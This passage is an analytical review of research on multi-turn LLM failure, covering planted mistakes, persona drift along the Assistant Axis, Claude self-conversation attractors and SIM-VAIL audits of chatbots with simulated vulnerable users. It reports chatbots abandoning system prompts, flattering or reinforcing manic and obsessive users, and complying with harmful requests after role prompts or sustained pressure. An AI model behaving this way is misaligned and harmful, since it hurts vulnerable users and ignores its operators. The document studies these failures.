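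Most of these drafts came from other models, so these results show that wrong text in the context matters, whoever wrote it. In one test, however, GPT-OSS-20B answered a question and then received its own answer as a draft to improve, for several rounds. Its accuracy gradually declined, so this model, at least, did worse when it saw its previous attempt than when it saw none. When it instead wrote many independent answers and the software took the most common one, accuracy rose with the number of answers.

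### Repeating an answer already in the transcript

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared the assistant's mistakes with the user's. In one condition, the user asks a question, the assistant's turn contains a wrong answer, and the user repeats the question without comment, sometimes several times. In the other, the user asks once but suggests the wrong answer. They tested three commercial models and seven small open ones.

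Their summary reports drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and both figures need some unpacking. "Mathematics" here means 43 questions about the positions and intersections of shapes. The 38% is a relative drop, averaged over the three commercial models and over both conditions. The individual results vary a great deal:

| Model | No mistake in context | Two wrong assistant replies | Wrong suggestion by user |
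|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

After two wrong assistant replies, GPT-4.1 lost 29 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5.

For coding, Nam and colleagues started with 511 problems and chose, separately for each model, 50 that the model had failed on its first try. The planted mistake was the model's most common wrong solution. Accuracy fell by 36% after five wrong assistant replies and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. The comparison within each model is fair because it uses the same 50 problems with and without the mistake. But the size of these drops can't be generalized to all coding problems, because the model was already likely to get these 50 wrong.

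Repeating the planted mistake lowered scores further. In three small models tested on six sets of multiple-choice questions, one planted mistake lowered the average score by 10% to 42% of its original value, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. Relative to the original score, the additional loss was smallest for Qwen3-4B, whose average fell from 65.1% with no mistakes to 58.8% with one and 49.3% with five. Repetitions also make the conversation longer, and the tests didn't include an equally long history with neutral replies, so length could explain a small part of the additional loss.

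Nam and colleagues tested seven small models on graduate-level science questions with four options. After ten planted mistakes, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers were the planted option, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen evenly among the three wrong options. This failure differs from the one in the running-sum task, where each turn has a new correct answer and repeating an old one doesn't help. Chatbot testers should record the two separately, because a recurring bug and a general loss of accuracy over a conversation may have different causes.

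GPT-4.1's accuracy on each problem without planted mistakes barely predicted its accuracy with them (a rank correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so the problems it solved reliably without a planted mistake were largely the ones it still solved after one. Nam and colleagues' conclusion that being good at a problem offers little protection against planted mistakes therefore fits GPT-4.1 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

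Correct earlier replies can also affect later ones. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct program five times and then had it solve the same problem 50 times. On three of five problems, it wrote exactly the same program in all 50 attempts, where it had previously written 13, 3 and 27 different ones. In a second test, they took one of a model's own answers to an open-ended question, repeated it five times in the history and collected 50 more answers. On a set of real user questions called PRISM, the average number of different answers fell from 49 to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 48 to 46 for GPT-4.1. These counts treat any change of wording as a new answer, so they measure copying of text better than narrowing of ideas. Because the model had produced the repeated answer itself, the second test is closer to a real conversation than most of the others.

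The models also changed sides on controversial questions. They had to answer yes or no to 56 claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees. In a fresh conversation they gave their less usual answer about 3% of the time. After a history in which the assistant had already given that answer twice, they gave it 28% of the time. When instead the user professed a strong belief in it, the figure was 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most affected by the assistant's supposed earlier answers, at 40%, compared with 25% for the user's opinion. On the questions about shapes the order was reversed, and the user's mistake did it more harm. So whether the user's messages or the model's own replies have more influence can depend on the task, even for a single model. (The comparison isn't exact, because the assistant gave the answer twice and the user only once.)

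In one small test, three small models answered the same question up to three times, with the attempts they had already generated in view. Qwen2.5-3B scored 29% on the science questions with one attempt and 37% with three. If a correct answer on any attempt counted as a success, the score could not have gone down, so the increase may not contradict the main result, although it appears to.

### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

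In all of these experiments, the experimenters decide in advance what the earlier replies will be. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) let the models write their own. They split tasks with complete instructions into fragments. For example, one arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A small language model played the user. The study covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

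Models performed on average 39% worse when the instructions were split across messages than when one message contained them all. Rewording the instructions as fragments does not explain the drop, because models that got all the fragments at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95% of their original performance. Splitting the instructions into just two fragments was enough to cause problems. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their single-message performance, about the same as the other models.

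Laban and colleagues had each model attempt each task ten times, so they could separate lost ability from inconsistency. They define *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, roughly its score on a good run. *Unreliability* is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one. Dividing the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same task averaged about 50 points out of 100. So the models could usually still do the task, but they did it much less consistently from run to run.

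Lowering the temperature did little to help. At temperature 0, the gap for GPT-4o was under 3 points with complete instructions but still about 30 points in the piecemeal conversations, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Laban and colleagues explain that a one-token difference early in a conversation can lead to growing differences later. This is some of the best evidence that chance variation in early replies affects how a conversation ends. Those replies need not be rare, since the gap persisted at temperature 0. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so some of the divergence may have come through the user's messages.

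Answering too early seems to be part of the problem. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. A conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so models that answered early had more chances to succeed and still did worse. Laban and colleagues think that a model that answers early fills the gaps in the instructions with guesses, then fails to drop them when the real information arrives. The growing length of the answers fits this explanation. Final answers in the piecemeal conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions, and even the correct programs were 27% longer.

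The link between early answers and low scores is only a correlation. Some problems may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to solve. An experimenter could test whether early answers lower scores by replacing the premature answer in the history with a request for more information and leaving the user's messages unchanged. Premature answers are also not rare, since the models usually attempted an answer in the first turn of the other four kinds of task.

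Another test measured how much the earlier conversation lowers a model's score. After giving the instructions in pieces, the user sent one more message that repeated all of them. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this message and 59.1 without it, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same bulleted instructions in a fresh conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18. The model's own replies, the user's fragmented instructions or the conversation's length could explain this drop, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* suggests that the replies are only part of the cause.

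Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models are at fault. They attribute the loss in performance to a gap between what the user means and what the model thinks they mean, and report that a method aimed at this gap substantially reduces the loss. Both explanations could be partly right. A vague first message could lead the model to guess wrongly what the user wants, and the presence of that guess in the conversation could then make the misunderstanding harder to correct.

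### False claims within a single reply

Researchers first noticed this kind of error inside single replies. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with false claims. When the researchers showed each model its own false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Most of the false claims therefore came from having to justify an answer already given, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

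Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the same effect in newer models writing long factual texts. A claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one. The ratio of these two probabilities rose with model size, from 1.08 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 1.71 for one with 8 billion. Over the same range, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. That drop alone can raise the ratio, which can't exceed 1.35 when the chance after a true claim is 74%. But the absolute difference also grew, from roughly 6 percentage points to roughly 21.

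This weakly suggests that errors do more harm where they are less common, as one would expect if rare replies mattered more. The evidence is weak because it compares different models, and the larger one differs from the smaller one in many ways besides how often it makes things up. Isolating the effect of rarity would require comparing a common error and a rare error by the *same* model. False claims also cluster for reasons unrelated to the text already written. For example, an obscure person's early life is harder to get right than their career. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by also analysing only replies that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained.

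### Comparing a common error with a rare one

None of these studies tested whether rare replies do more damage. The wrong totals in the running-sum task were artificial. In *Pigeonholing*, the planted mistake was either the model's most common one or, for multiple-choice questions, a wrong option chosen at random. When a model had answered a question about shapes correctly in all 50 attempts, Nam and colleagues instead planted a random number between 0 and 100, an error the model had not made. But these were the questions the model found easiest, so comparing them with the others would not separate the effect of a rare error from the effect of an easy question.

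The yes-or-no claims come closest, because the models normally gave the planted answer only about 3% of the time. After it had appeared twice in the history, they gave it roughly nine times as often as in a fresh conversation. But the comparison should be with a conversation in which the model has already given its *usual* answer twice. If seeing the usual answer makes the model stick to it, the ratio from that comparison could be much higher than nine.

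A proper test would begin by sampling several thousand replies to one message. In 5,000 samples, a reply that occurs once in 500 tries should appear about ten times. The experimenter would then choose a rare wrong reply, a common wrong reply of the same length, and a typical correct reply. They would put each reply in its own copy of the conversation, add the same user message after it, and have the model continue each copy many times.

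Making the two errors equally bad is difficult because rare replies are often more extreme than common ones, as "a historic discovery" is more extreme than "a promising idea". An extreme reply might do more damage just because the model has more to retract. Arithmetic avoids this problem. If the correct total is 57, then 47 and 67 are equally far off, but a model may produce one far more often than the other. In the running-sum task, an experimenter could plant either number at turn 50 and measure the model's accuracy from turn 51 onwards.

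For multiple-choice questions, some of the work could begin with data like those in *Pigeonholing*. The planted options were random, so they would include some that the model often chose anyway and some that it almost never chose. Sorting the results by how often the model picked each option in a fresh conversation would give a first estimate. The analysis would have to account for the fact that a common error recurs partly because the model would have made it regardless. Suppose that planting a common wrong option raises its frequency from 30% to 60%, and planting a rare one raises its frequency from 1% to 31%. Both rise by 30 percentage points, but the first doubles and the second becomes 31 times as frequent. The difference in percentage points is the right measure of how much harm a planted reply adds.

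It's unclear whether a rare error would influence later replies more than a common one. The earlier calculation with the flatterer suggests that it should. But the model may also find a rare error easier to recognise as a mistake, and would then be more likely to correct it than to build on it.

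## Measuring drift from the trained assistant character

Persona drift is harder to detect than a wrong total, which researchers can check against the correct one. A chatbot can turn from a careful assistant into a devoted admirer over 20 replies without any single reply being clearly wrong. To measure this drift, researchers need a definition of the original character and a number for how far a reply is from it.

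### Drift from a written instruction

The simplest way to measure drift is to give the model an instruction that a program can check. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, wrote 100 such system prompts, each with a short program that scores a reply from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the score is the probability that the reply is in French, according to language-detection software. Two copies of a model then talked to each other for eight rounds, one as the user and one as the assistant, each with its own system prompt. Afterwards the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question (such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?") and scored the new answer. This form of branching keeps the test questions out of the main conversation.

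In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with randomly paired system prompts, the model increasingly ignored its own prompt over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's, so an assistant told to speak French might start acting very happy because the other copy was told to. GPT-3.5 drifted less, and its adherence to its prompt fell by about 10%. Both models are now several generations old.

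Li and colleagues suspected that the transformer's attention step causes the drift. In 12 conversations with a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, they measured the share of one attention head's attention that went to the system prompt. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, after new text from the user had arrived. If the drop came from dilution alone, as the text got longer, the share would have fallen a little with every new token.

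They explain this with a geometric argument about a simplified transformer. The vectors for the system prompt occupy a narrow cone in a space with thousands of dimensions. Text that the model generates stays inside or very close to the cone spanned by the existing text, but a user's text can point in new directions and widen it. The user's messages would then weaken the system prompt, while the model's own replies would have almost no such effect. This counts against the idea that the model's own replies cause drift, though the argument leaves out large parts of a real network. It also covers only the region that the text spans, so the content of a reply could still matter.

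The attention measurements show only that attention and obedience fall together. When Li and colleagues artificially raised attention to the system prompt, obedience improved, which is some evidence that the link is causal. But falling attention to the system prompt can't explain all persona drift, because chatbots also drift in conversations without one.

### Building the Assistant Axis

When no written instruction specifies a character, drift is measured from the one that post-training produced. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, and each layer of a transformer produces a vector of several thousand of them for every token. The procedure has four steps.

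1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
2. The model answered every question under every system prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also gave 1,200 answers as itself, either with no system prompt or with one like "Respond as yourself".
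3. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that weren't.
4. They averaged the activations from the middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, which gave one vector per role and one for the default assistant.

The Assistant Axis is the assistant's vector minus the average of the role vectors:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r .$$

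A new reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average activation with $v$. A higher value means that the model's internal state is closer to its state when it answers as itself.

Any two averages can be subtracted, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that $v$ means anything, but Lu and colleagues have good evidence that it does. They computed the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using the assistant's vector, and it was close to $v$ (a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction). Consultants and reviewers were at one end, with the default assistant almost at the extreme, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The roles were arranged along this direction in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

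Second, they changed the models' behaviour by adding or subtracting multiples of $v$ as the models wrote. When pushed away from the assistant end and asked where it came from, Qwen, in the role of an economist, claimed to be from São Paulo. Llama and Gemma, pushed further, switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made all three models less likely to comply with harmful requests that gave them a villainous role.

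The axis is still a very coarse summary. On ordinary chat data, all the main directions along which roles differ together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and most of the rest probably reflects the reply's topic and wording. A single number also can't show what kind of character a model has drifted toward, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant.

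### Which conversations drift

For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. There were 100 conversations of each kind, from five invented users with 20 topics each, and each ran for up to 15 turns. The models under test had no system prompt, and a person checked that the transcripts read naturally.

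In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted much further. This happened for all three models with all three simulated users.

The curve for each kind of conversation is an average, which can hide how drift happens. If every conversation jumped suddenly at a random turn, the average of 100 of them would still slope down smoothly. An account based on one rare reply would predict a sudden jump, and telling that from a slow slide requires the curves of individual conversations. The few that Lu and colleagues plot include slow slides, such as one in a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a user in growing distress. But they chose these conversations as case studies, so the curves can't show how common slow slides are.

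To test whether a model's position on the axis matters for its behaviour, the researchers combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They followed each with 440 harmful requests, such as one for advice on running a ransomware attack. Models further from the assistant end in the first turn gave harmful replies more often in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the second reply was harmful. Harmful replies were very rare near the assistant end.

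This correlation comes from assigned roles, not natural drift. The role was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, and an instruction to be a demon could by itself produce both an unusual position and a harmful answer. A model that reached the same position through ten turns of emotional conversation might behave better or worse.

### What the latest user message predicts

To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages for each model into vectors that represent their meaning. They then fitted a regression to predict the next reply's position from the message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the *change* from the model's previous position. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

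This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that a chatbot's own replies make it drift. If earlier replies mostly determined the model's position, the same message should lead to very different positions in different conversations, and the message alone would predict the position poorly. As one might expect, assistant-like replies followed requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit, and models moved away from the assistant character when users disclosed something painful, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience.

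But the simulated users were responding to the model's replies. One example that Lu and colleagues give of a drift-causing message begins "You're still hedging", which no user would write unless the model had just hedged. A message like that predicts the next reply partly because it contains information about the previous ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the context of the conversation.

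The messages also came from all four kinds of conversation. A message about a shaky first pottery class is easy to tell from one about software tests, and the models' typical positions in the two settings are far apart, so the regression could score well based on subject alone. Fitting it within only the therapy-like conversations would be more informative.

The low figure for the change is harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose that each message sets the position, apart from some fresh random noise, and that nothing else carries over from one reply to the next. If $R^2$ is the share of variance in position that the message explains, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages, then in a simple linear model the message explains this share of the variance in the change:

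$$R^2_{\text{change}}=\frac{(1-\rho)^2\,R^2}{2\,(1-\rho R^2)} .$$

With $R^2=0.65$, this comes to about 0.33 if the messages are unrelated ($\rho=0$) and 0.10 if $\rho=0.56$, which seems plausible for a conversation that stays on one subject. So a model with no inertia could produce the observed figure, but so could a model that mostly stays where it was, because its changes would be small and largely random.

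Adding the previous position to the regression would show how much it improves the prediction. It would not separate the effect of the earlier replies from that of the earlier user messages, because the previous position reflects both. That would require an edited history, as in the running-sum task, but with replies that are more measured inserted into a therapy-like conversation.

Lu and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They replayed several conversations with identical user messages while using activation capping to hold the model's activations within the assistant's normal range, and the model gave quite different replies. But because the cap itself keeps the activations in that range, the replay doesn't show how the replies affected them. If they had switched the cap off for the last reply only, they could have compared two transcripts that differed only in the assistant's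 turns.

In one of their conversations, the first message told Qwen 3 32B to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model complied. The user then mixed in ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Enough of these moved the model's position on the axis back to the normal range, although its unethical replies were still in the context. But a normal position did not reliably mean the model would refuse harmful requests. When the user next asked about a fake passport, it refused in only half of the reruns.

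The user's messages caused a partial recovery of the kind that mattered so much in the earlier calculation. Without a villainous role to play, the three models gave harmful answers to requests like these at most 4.5% of the time. If Qwen refused only half the time, then the role or its own earlier replies were still affecting it in a way that the axis didn't measure.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

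Another way to see how a model drifts without human input is to have two copies of it talk to each other. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on testing the model, describes such conversations, which began with only a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emoji or blank space that stood for silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it did not deliberately train the model to behave this way.

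An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. Word counts indicate how regular the pattern was. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In the Asterisk interview *Claude Finds God*, one of the researchers recalls that basically all of the conversations followed the same path, differing only in flavour and exact endpoint.

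A single rare reply can't account for this drift. If drift began with a reply that has a 1 in 500 chance at each turn, only about 6% of conversations would have started drifting by turn 30. For more than half to do so, the chance would have to be at least 2.3% per turn, or one in 44. A small shift at every turn is a more natural explanation, since nearly every conversation went through the same changes in the same order.

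Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) proposes that Claude has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, too small to notice in an ordinary reply, which grows as the model keeps building on its own output. Hypothetically, if each turn were 10% more spiritual than the one before, the conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual after 30 turns, even though no reply would be rare given the message it answered.

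On this account, the model's own output matters a great deal and rare replies hardly matter. However, each copy reads the other's messages as a user's, so when a copy grows more and more enthusiastic, we can't tell from the transcripts whether it is following its own earlier replies or agreeing with an enthusiastic partner.

The pattern also appeared unprompted in Anthropic's automated tests, where another model gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached the blissful state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began with a plan for a criminal network on the darknet and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

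This lower figure fits a rare trigger much better. An event with a chance of about one in 360 per turn would produce 13% after 50 turns. A steady pull that most tasks are strong enough to counteract could also produce 13%. Repeating each test several times would distinguish the two explanations, because a rare trigger would occasionally make any of the tests end in bliss, while a steady pull would make the same few end there nearly every time.

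It is uncertain how far this applies to normal use. When Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually after discussing some philosophy and exchanging thanks but before the mysticism. Part of the effect may come from forcing a model to keep talking when it has nothing left to do, at a point where a human user would have ended the conversation.

### End states in debates between models

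Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested whether other models have end states of their own. They had pairs of models debate 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one side for and the other against. In "self-play", both debaters were copies of one model. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected how a model argued more than the topic itself. The endpoints are the vectors of the final replies.

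In self-play, the models started close together and moved apart, each towards its own region. This also happened when the debaters had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, which determine the chance draws in sampling, and the repeats ended in similar places. This suggests that the model tends to go there anyway, because if one unlucky reply decided where a conversation went, new draws should usually send it somewhere else. However, they repeated only selected settings and give no number for how closely the endpoints agreed.

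Their main measure of separation is less convincing. For each model $A$, they divide its average squared distance from the endpoints of its nearest rival $B$ by the spread of its own endpoints. The scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But if $W$ is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their centre $\mu$, the score works out to

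$$S=\frac{W_A+W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A},$$

which can never be below 1. Two models with exactly the same end region would score 2. An alternative score in the paper's appendix measures distances from the centre of $A$'s region instead. It equals the first score minus 1, and it is below 1 for four of the eight models. For those four, the nearest rival's endpoints are on average *closer* to the centre of the model's region than its own endpoints are.

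The models do tend to end in different regions, although those regions overlap heavily. The published figures imply a squared distance of about 0.10 between the centres for Grok 4.1 and the model closest to it, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas chance would produce about 0.02 with 20 topics. A standard measure of clustering, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.07 for endpoints grouped by model and −0.03 for endpoints grouped by topic.

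"Attractor" may also be too strong a word for most of the eight models. An attractor should make debates on different topics more alike by the end, and this happened for three of the models. For the other five, including both Claude models, the final replies on different topics were further apart than the first ones.

Some drift was common to the models as a group. Average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the debaters had instructions to take opposite sides. Cautious qualifications became much rarer. Li and colleagues saw similar drift with system prompts. This combination would be bad for the invented physicist, because the chatbot would agree more and hedge less as the conversation went on.

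Debates between different models help separate a model's own tendencies from its partner's influence. Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and measured how far along this line the model ended up. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way towards its partners on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way, but it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. Models that debated Claude Haiku picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

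These percentages probably overstate the partner's influence. The line starts from a self-play endpoint that is partly due to chance. If that endpoint was unusual, the model would tend to end up somewhere more typical next time, and some of that movement would count as movement towards the partner. Even a model that ignored its partner completely would therefore score above zero. A second self-play run, measured along the same line, would show how much to subtract. Until someone does this, the results support only the general conclusion that where a model ends up depends on both the model and its partner.

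### Reasoning models and newer chatbots

Lu and colleagues did not study frontier models, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so their measurements may not carry over to current chatbots. Thinking could plausibly make a difference, as it did in the running-sum task. Measuring drift along the axis also requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial models, so much of the evidence about those models comes from reading transcripts.

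The blissful ending has become less typical of Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers 200 self-conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Two online summaries of the card, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* and *Section 7*, report that its table gives the most common topic for five of the models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
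| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether it is only performing | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Claude Opus 4 is lower than the 90% to 100% in its system card, probably because the system card figure includes every conversation that explored consciousness, while the 35% includes only those in which consciousness was the main topic. By the end of 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview was discussing, coherently but in circles, why it couldn't end them. This again looks like a side effect of having to continue.

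A 2026 forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes the same kind of test with other companies' models, using five opening prompts and 30 turns. GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and procedures. When a system prompt forbade this, it began with a natural conversation about being busy but had built another decision procedure by turn 22. Its return to procedures despite the instructions is good evidence of a steady tendency. Grok ended in incoherent text and farewells that never finished. Neither OLMo 3 Think, an open reasoning model, nor OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a related model without the reasoning training, had a single end state. This comparison is weak evidence about reasoning in general because there were so few conversations per model.

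Some models seem to have several end states. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) found five clusters in conversations with DeepSeek-V3, and the content of the starting conversation strongly affected which one the model reached. One cluster was sensual, probably because about a fifth of the starting conversations were close to pornographic. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such cluster under the same treatment.

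The forum post also mentions a theory that models in these conversations are off-distribution and fall back on what they learned in pretraining. Its tests on intermediate versions of OLMo fit this theory poorly. At one point in post-training, every conversation got stuck repeating polite assistant phrases word for word, such as offers to help with whatever was on the other speaker's mind. After the next stage of training, the conversations became varied again. Post-training therefore strongly influences how these conversations develop, and the repeated phrases exaggerated the assistant character. GPT-5.2's frameworks could be an exaggeration of it too. A monitor that looks only for replies that are *less* assistant-like than usual could miss both.

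## Finding the turn at which a supportive conversation becomes harmful

Warmth and reassurance are part of the assistant character, so a chatbot can harm someone without departing from it. Suppose a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) keeps asking whether they really locked the door. "You locked it, you're safe" is a kind answer, but by the eighth time, the answers have become part of the compulsion. A tester who read any one of those replies alone would find little wrong with it, and it is hard to say which one caused the harm.

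Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). Their testing system, SIM-VAIL, simulates such conversations and scores every turn. The team also took many of the conversations, changed one message in each and compared what followed.

### How SIM-VAIL scores a conversation

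In each test, one language model plays the user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third does the scoring. The simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky plan or agree that a symptom is nothing to worry about, which gives 30 profiles. One of them, a user in a manic state who wants to hear that their big ideas are bound to succeed, closely resembles the invented physicist. The team ran each profile three times against nine chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, producing 810 conversations and 6,329 turns.

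Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. The simulated user had instructions to stay in character, steer towards its aim without naming it, and try to make the chatbot fail. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, therefore warns against using the results to estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use.

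The scorer rates "concerning behaviour" from 1 to 10. To check it, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of single turns. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automatic scores, while ratings of the same turn by two doctors correlated at 0.41. The scorer therefore agrees with a doctor about as well as a second doctor does, but the agreement is weak. At 0.49, one rating accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, and a reply that scores 7 could easily have scored 5 with a different rater. Agreement was better for whole conversations (0.73), although the psychiatrist who rated those was Weilnhammer.

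### Rising concern, and recovery

Concern rose with turn number, fastest with the manic and psychotic users. Length alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because the chatbots scored clearly lower with simulated users who had the same six aims but no mental-health problem. But the user's messages might explain it, since someone who pushes a chatbot towards a failure for ten turns could produce rising scores even if the chatbot ignored its own earlier replies.

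Another problem is how Weilnhammer and colleagues handled conversations that stopped early. To compare curves of equal length, they carried the last score forward to turn ten. Since conversations tended to stop after a failure, this fills the later turns with high scores. The statistical test of the trend presumably included these filled-in turns, because its 7,289 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated from them) exceed the number of real turns. The filled-in scores seem to have done little harm, since the average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points when the team continued the stopped conversations to turn ten.

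They then used a clustering program to sort the 810 curves by shape, and four groups fitted best:

- *Low risk*: concern hardly rises at all.
- *Gradual escalation*: concern builds up over many turns.
- *Early escalation*: concern appears just after the first turn and stays high.
- *Recovery*: concern rises and then falls.

These labels are convenient, but the groups aren't sharply separated. They scored only 0.32 on a standard measure of separation, which can go up to 1. The average curve for "gradual escalation" could also hide sudden jumps that happen at different turns in different conversations, as could the average curves for persona drift. The team has published the transcripts and scores, so anyone can check individual conversations for such jumps.

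The recovery group matters most, because the risk in a long conversation depends heavily on the chance of recovery. Some chatbots recovered even though the user was still pushing them away from recovery. But some of these apparent recoveries may be artefacts of the scoring. The scorer is so noisy that an ordinary reply will sometimes get a high score, and when the next few replies score normally, the curve looks like a recovery.

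At the other extreme, some models don't recover at all. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) had another model press three small reasoning models for dangerous information over 15 turns. They found that a model can give an unsafe reply and then repeat it for the rest of the conversation. They don't say how often this happened. Because the attacker kept pressing throughout, it's also unclear whether the model was copying its earlier reply or giving the same answer to the same pressure.

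### Changing one message

The first version of the SIM-VAIL paper had no experiments with branched conversations. The team added them after a reviewer objected, according to the published *Peer Review File*, that the rising scores didn't show a loop. A chatbot that grew steadily worse with any user in crisis, whatever that user wrote, would produce the same curves.

The team defined the turning point as the first chatbot reply that scored 7 or more and had at least one turn after it. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two eligible conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the individual turns, so that count depends on its scoring of its own replies, and the team found that models tend to score their own output leniently. But it still had the lowest score of the nine chatbots when GPT-5 played both the user and the scorer. The other eight chatbots had 518 eligible conversations,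 and the published results cover 482.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the user message that came just before the turning point so that the same person, in the same voice, sounded less certain and more willing to slow down. To give an invented example, "I've never been clearer, I'm handing in my notice tomorrow" might become "I'm handing in my notice tomorrow, though I've hardly slept and maybe I should wait a week." The chatbot then generated new replies to both versions. Its replies to the calmer message were much less concerning, with a T value of −38.29.

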